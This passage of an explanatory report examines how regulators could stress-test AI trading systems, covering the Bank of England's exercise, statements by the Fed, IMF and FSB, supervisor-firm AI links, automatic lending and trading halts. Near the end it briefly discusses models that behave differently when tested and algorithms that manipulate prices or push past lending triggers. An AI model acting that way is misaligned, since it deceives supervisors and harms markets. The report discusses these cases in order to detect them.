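After prices fell, some insurers and pension schemes offered to buy corporate bonds in the second week. But most banks cut the amount they would buy by at least 20%, and nearly all the sellers still wanted to sell. Orders without a buyer fell only from about £3 billion to £2 billion. Potential buyers told the Bank they would need weeks or months to enter the market, because they had to study the companies, arrange financing or get permission from their investors.

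The Bank calls this a "jump to illiquidity", in which sellers arrive much faster than buyers. It found no sign that falling corporate bond prices would then set off many further sales. Most of the damage came from the first wave of sales, which is some evidence against assuming strong feedback in every market.

### What firms got wrong about one another

More than half the fund managers counted on extra repo to meet urgent cash needs. In a repo, a firm hands over a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back later, much like a secured loan. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have provided extra repo. The banks refused because they worried that their customers might default. They had enough money, and they drew £20 billion from the Bank of England's lending facilities during the scenario.

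Firms also overestimated the rise in initial margin, the collateral that clearing houses hold against possible future losses. The typical increase forecast by the banks and brokers that deal with clearing houses was nine times the clearing houses' own forecast. These firms had extrapolated from earlier crises, such as March 2020, when initial margin rose by 40% worldwide in a few weeks. But by 2023 the clearing houses' models included data from that crisis, and clearing houses already required more collateral in normal times, so the scenario raised initial margin by less than 5%.

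The opposite error is also possible. The Bank warns that as recent crises drop out of the data firms use, risk limits may loosen across the system and then tighten suddenly in the next crisis.

Firms in the exercise predicted each other's behaviour best when it followed a simple rule. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds use borrowed money to hold gilts that match pension promises. In 2022, these funds and pension schemes sold about £38 billion of gilts in three weeks. In the exercise, the LDI funds asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion. In most cases, their managers would raise it by selling particular assets under instructions agreed in advance, whatever the price. Other firms can plan for a rule like this, even though it does harm when many funds follow it at once. They couldn't plan for a learning algorithm that sold in the same way under a rule nobody knew.

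### How long the answers last

The gilt market absorbed the shock in the exercise, with purchases broadly matching sales of about £4.7 billion. But the result depended on firms' positions on 31 October 2023. Hedge funds were then net lenders of cash in the gilt repo market, but a year later they were borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank estimates that a similar shock in October 2024, with banks cutting their repo lending to hedge funds by 10%, could have added up to £5 billion of gilt sales. That would have used up all the banks' remaining willingness to buy.

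Planned reactions are also weaker evidence than real ones. Managers who say they would buy £500 million of bonds have not yet seen their own losses, and the Bank accepts that they might be more cautious in a real crisis.

For algorithms, the larger gap is that the Bank consulted trading firms that are not banks but did not include them as participants. It also used a simplified picture of markets, parts of which trade at very high speed. The exercise therefore shows a good deal about managers' plans but very little about what their trading programs would do.

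The Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* describes a second exercise, launched in December 2025, on private markets. These include loans to companies and stakes in them that do not trade on an exchange. People negotiate most of these deals, so the exercise will probably add little to what is known about trading algorithms.

### The British dispute over AI stress tests

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance and said that the Bank and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. Breeden (2026) rejected the "wait and see" description in the Bank's reply of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, and listed the work already under way.

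| Work described in the letter | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | How investment in AI and its adoption could affect the economy and markets |
| AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests | Whether firms can withstand attacks and failures |
| Simulations with foreign central banks | When AI trading agents might herd |

Breeden agreed in her letter that stress tests are valuable for understanding AI, and wrote that the scenario analysis would inform the Bank's wider stress testing, including system-wide exercises. She did not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress test or say that firms would have to test their algorithms against a common scenario.

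An "AI-specific" test could mean a test of a shock that AI causes, such as a collapse in the share prices of AI companies, or a test of how AI systems would react to any shock, including one unrelated to AI. The Bank can add the first kind to its existing tests. Only the simulations address the second kind directly, and they use artificial agents instead of the systems that firms have deployed.

The Bank had some reason not to hurry. Its Financial Policy Committee had found that firms were not yet using generative or agentic AI in ways that threatened the whole system, so a test in early 2026 might have found little. But the committee expected the risk to grow, possibly fast. The first system-wide exercise took 17 months from launch to final report. If the Bank waits until AI agents are common to start a similar exercise, firms may have replaced those agents by the time it reports. This favours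 developing the method early, even if the first tests find little.

In her June speech, Breeden went further than the letter, saying that AI makes exercises with several rounds more important and should change how the Bank runs them, perhaps with a "digital twin" of the financial system. Project Logos, the simulated market of AI and rule-based asset managers, began the same month. The Bank and the FCA later published their survey of AI use, and in November the Financial Policy Committee discussed the danger of agents acting alike. None of these steps tested firms' own trading algorithms together in a simulated crisis.

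### The Federal Reserve, the IMF and the Financial Stability Board

American officials have said more about the dangers than about how to test for them. On 16 November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave his fourth speech on AI in a year, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he warned that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data could react alike, but added that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

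Barr's other concern was bank deposits. An agent could detect signs of trouble at a bank and immediately move its owner's money. If many customers had similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports that he called for strict authentication, explicit consent to each action and technical limits on what agents can do. Requiring customers to approve every transfer would also slow a run. Neither these reports nor CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* mentions a plan for AI-specific stress tests.

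Such runs may not happen soon. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) points to technical hurdles and to depositors' habit of leaving their money where it is. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Cook (2026), another Fed governor, cites Hansen and Lee's experiment as a sign that AI agents could cause fewer bubbles than people do. But that experiment tested only whether agents copy one another, not the danger Barr described.

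In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Tobias Adrian (2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) says that the real test of AI lending will come when defaults rise and credit tightens. He is most concerned about how it will perform then, which nobody has yet observed. He asks for sound governance and for models to be explained well enough for supervisors to judge the risks, but does not propose a stress test. Waiting for a downturn would produce better data than a questionnaire, but lenders would already have made the loans by then.

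The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, has concentrated on how firms adopt AI, and in June 2026 it began a consultation on sound practices. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, warned in August that advanced AI could change the speed and scale of cyberattacks, according to Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026). Bailey's priority was the safe release of new models, which could prevent some shocks but would not show how trading programs react to those that still occur.

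### Supervisors' AI and firms' AI

Danielsson and Uthemann propose linking a supervisor's AI system to those of financial firms, so that the supervisor could collect firms' reactions much faster than with a questionnaire. The supervisor's system would send a scenario to each firm's system, which would reply with the trades it would make. The supervisor's system would then calculate new prices, send them out, and repeat the process.

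More rounds can matter a great deal. In the earlier example of a 5% shock, algorithms that sell when prices fall hold 90% of the market, and each fall causes another 0.72 times as large.

| Rounds of replies | Total fall found |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 11.2% |
| 5 | 15.4% |
| 10 | 17.4% |

With two rounds, as in the Bank's exercise, the supervisor would find less than two-thirds of the eventual 17.9%. The supervisor would also learn from the replies how strong the feedback is, which it could not learn from prices in a market without algorithms. It would still need to know how far a given sale moves prices.

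A firm's managers may not know how their system would react, so linking the stress test directly to the program has the advantage of testing the program itself. The same question can also be repeated many times with little effort. If an LLM agent sells in 10% of cases, about 900 trials would usually measure that rate to within two percentage points. But the agent might respond to a headline or a detail of its instructions that the scenario leaves out. The program's decisions also may not be final, since managers can switch it off, as some did with their risk models in 2008.

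There is also evidence that some models behave differently in tests, a problem Breeden raises about AI in general. A supervisor's query could be easy to distinguish from live trading, for instance if it gave round numbers and no stream of orders. Running a copy of the program on a realistic data feed would make the two harder to tell apart. The supervisor could also replay a volatile morning and compare the program's replies with the trades it actually made. That would catch a program that behaves differently under test in mild falls, but there would be no such check for a crisis.

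Firms could also manipulate the answers. If a supervisor sets stricter limits for firms whose programs sell in a panic, firms have a reason to submit a version that sells less. If firms did this for a third of the selling algorithms in the example, submitting versions that hold instead, the supervisor would predict a fall of 9.6% rather than 17.9%. The Bank reduced this incentive in its exercise by making clear that it was not testing individual firms, but that promise would be harder to keep with a permanent link. Fining firms whose later trades contradict their replies would help, but a firm that retrains its program every night could contradict an earlier reply without having meant to mislead.

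If a central bank's system suddenly asked every bank how it would respond to the failure of one named competitor, the question itself might cause trouble, because the banks' systems could take it as a sign that the competitor was at risk. Routine queries about many invented scenarios would reveal less about the central bank's concerns.

Even with these flaws, the links could show that 60 firms' systems all sell the same bond in response to the same event. A supervisor could then investigate the shared model or ask firms to hold more cash, without needing an accurate price forecast. The links are much less suitable for setting a precise capital requirement, because firms would answer less honestly and the requirement would depend on the numbers that the method measures worst.

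### Lending that starts automatically

If programs can start a run in minutes, a central bank that needs a day to agree on a response may act too late. The automatic lending facilities that Danielsson and Uthemann recommend would remove this delay, and a credible facility might prevent some crises without making any loans.

The Bank's exercise suggests that it matters who can borrow. Banks used the existing facilities but mostly refused to lend more to funds, so cheap loans to banks did not solve the funds' problem. The Bank has since developed a facility that can lend directly to eligible firms other than banks when the gilt market is severely disrupted. But the Bank decides when to open it, so programs cannot rely on it as they could on one that opened automatically.

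Choosing the trigger requires crisis data, which is scarce. A facility set to open when the VIX volatility index passed 65 would have opened on 5 August 2024, when American shares fell by only 3%. A trigger based on several markets would be harder to set off by accident or to manipulate, but it might open the facility later in a real crisis. Barr cited research in which self-learning algorithms manipulated prices without instructions to do so. A program might similarly learn to push a price past the trigger to bring in central bank money.

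Support that firms know about in advance may also encourage them to take more risk before a crisis. In the run-or-stay game, a promise of support lowered the crisis threshold from 0.40 to 0.25, but that calculation assumed that *c*/*b*, the lowest chance of survival at which a firm stays, remained at 0.5. If firms responded by borrowing more, and *c*/*b* rose to 0.69, the threshold would return to 0.40. The system would then be as fragile as before, but firms would have larger debts and the central bank would be committed to lending.

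Charging a high interest rate and lending only against good collateral would weaken this incentive, as would limits on borrowing in normal times. Supervisors could also run a system-wide exercise twice, with and without the facility, to see how firms' plans change. This would measure how much the facility calms a crisis, but not how much extra risk firms would take in the years before it, because the exercise starts from what they own today.

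### Halting the whole market

A trading halt can work even if nobody foresaw the crisis. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 1987. They now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

In the 5% example, a trading halt triggered by a 7% fall would begin during the first wave of automated selling. The fall could end near 7% if firms used the pause to cancel their programs' orders, but it would still reach 17.9%, after another halt, if the programs waited and then continued. A halt therefore helps most when someone can use the time, such as to find a faulty program or announce central bank lending. In March 2020, the American market reached its low five days after its last halt, when the Federal Reserve expanded its bond purchases.

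Halts can also speed up selling. The pension fund in the running example faces a fall of 6%. If its program predicts that trading will stop at 7%, and the fund may need cash that day, the fund has a reason to sell immediately, and so do the others. Economists call this the magnet effect. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause at 5% and closure for the day at 7%. The market reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, and after the first pause prices took only minutes to fall to 7%. The authorities then suspended the system. Other worries were also pushing Chinese shares down, so the halts were probably only part of the cause.

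Breeden suggests studying whether markets need a similar safeguard for AI, such as a kill switch that limits or stops trading if faulty models cause a meltdown. A switch that stopped only automated programs would let people keep trading, but it would also remove the programs that were buying. To stop only the harmful programs, the authorities would have to identify them within minutes.

Adrian warns that trading halts and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets, and that AI could spread fast trading to those markets. The worst shortages in the Bank's exercise were in corporate bonds and repo, where firms mostly trade directly with one another and no single exchange can halt all trading. A halt in share trading may also lead investors to sell other assets instead.

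A halt also does not postpone debts. The trading firm in the last section had £6 million of cash and owed £8.3 million after an 8.3% fall. If a halt had stopped it from selling assets that afternoon, it would still have needed to find £2.3 million, probably by borrowing from a bank that was reluctant to lend.
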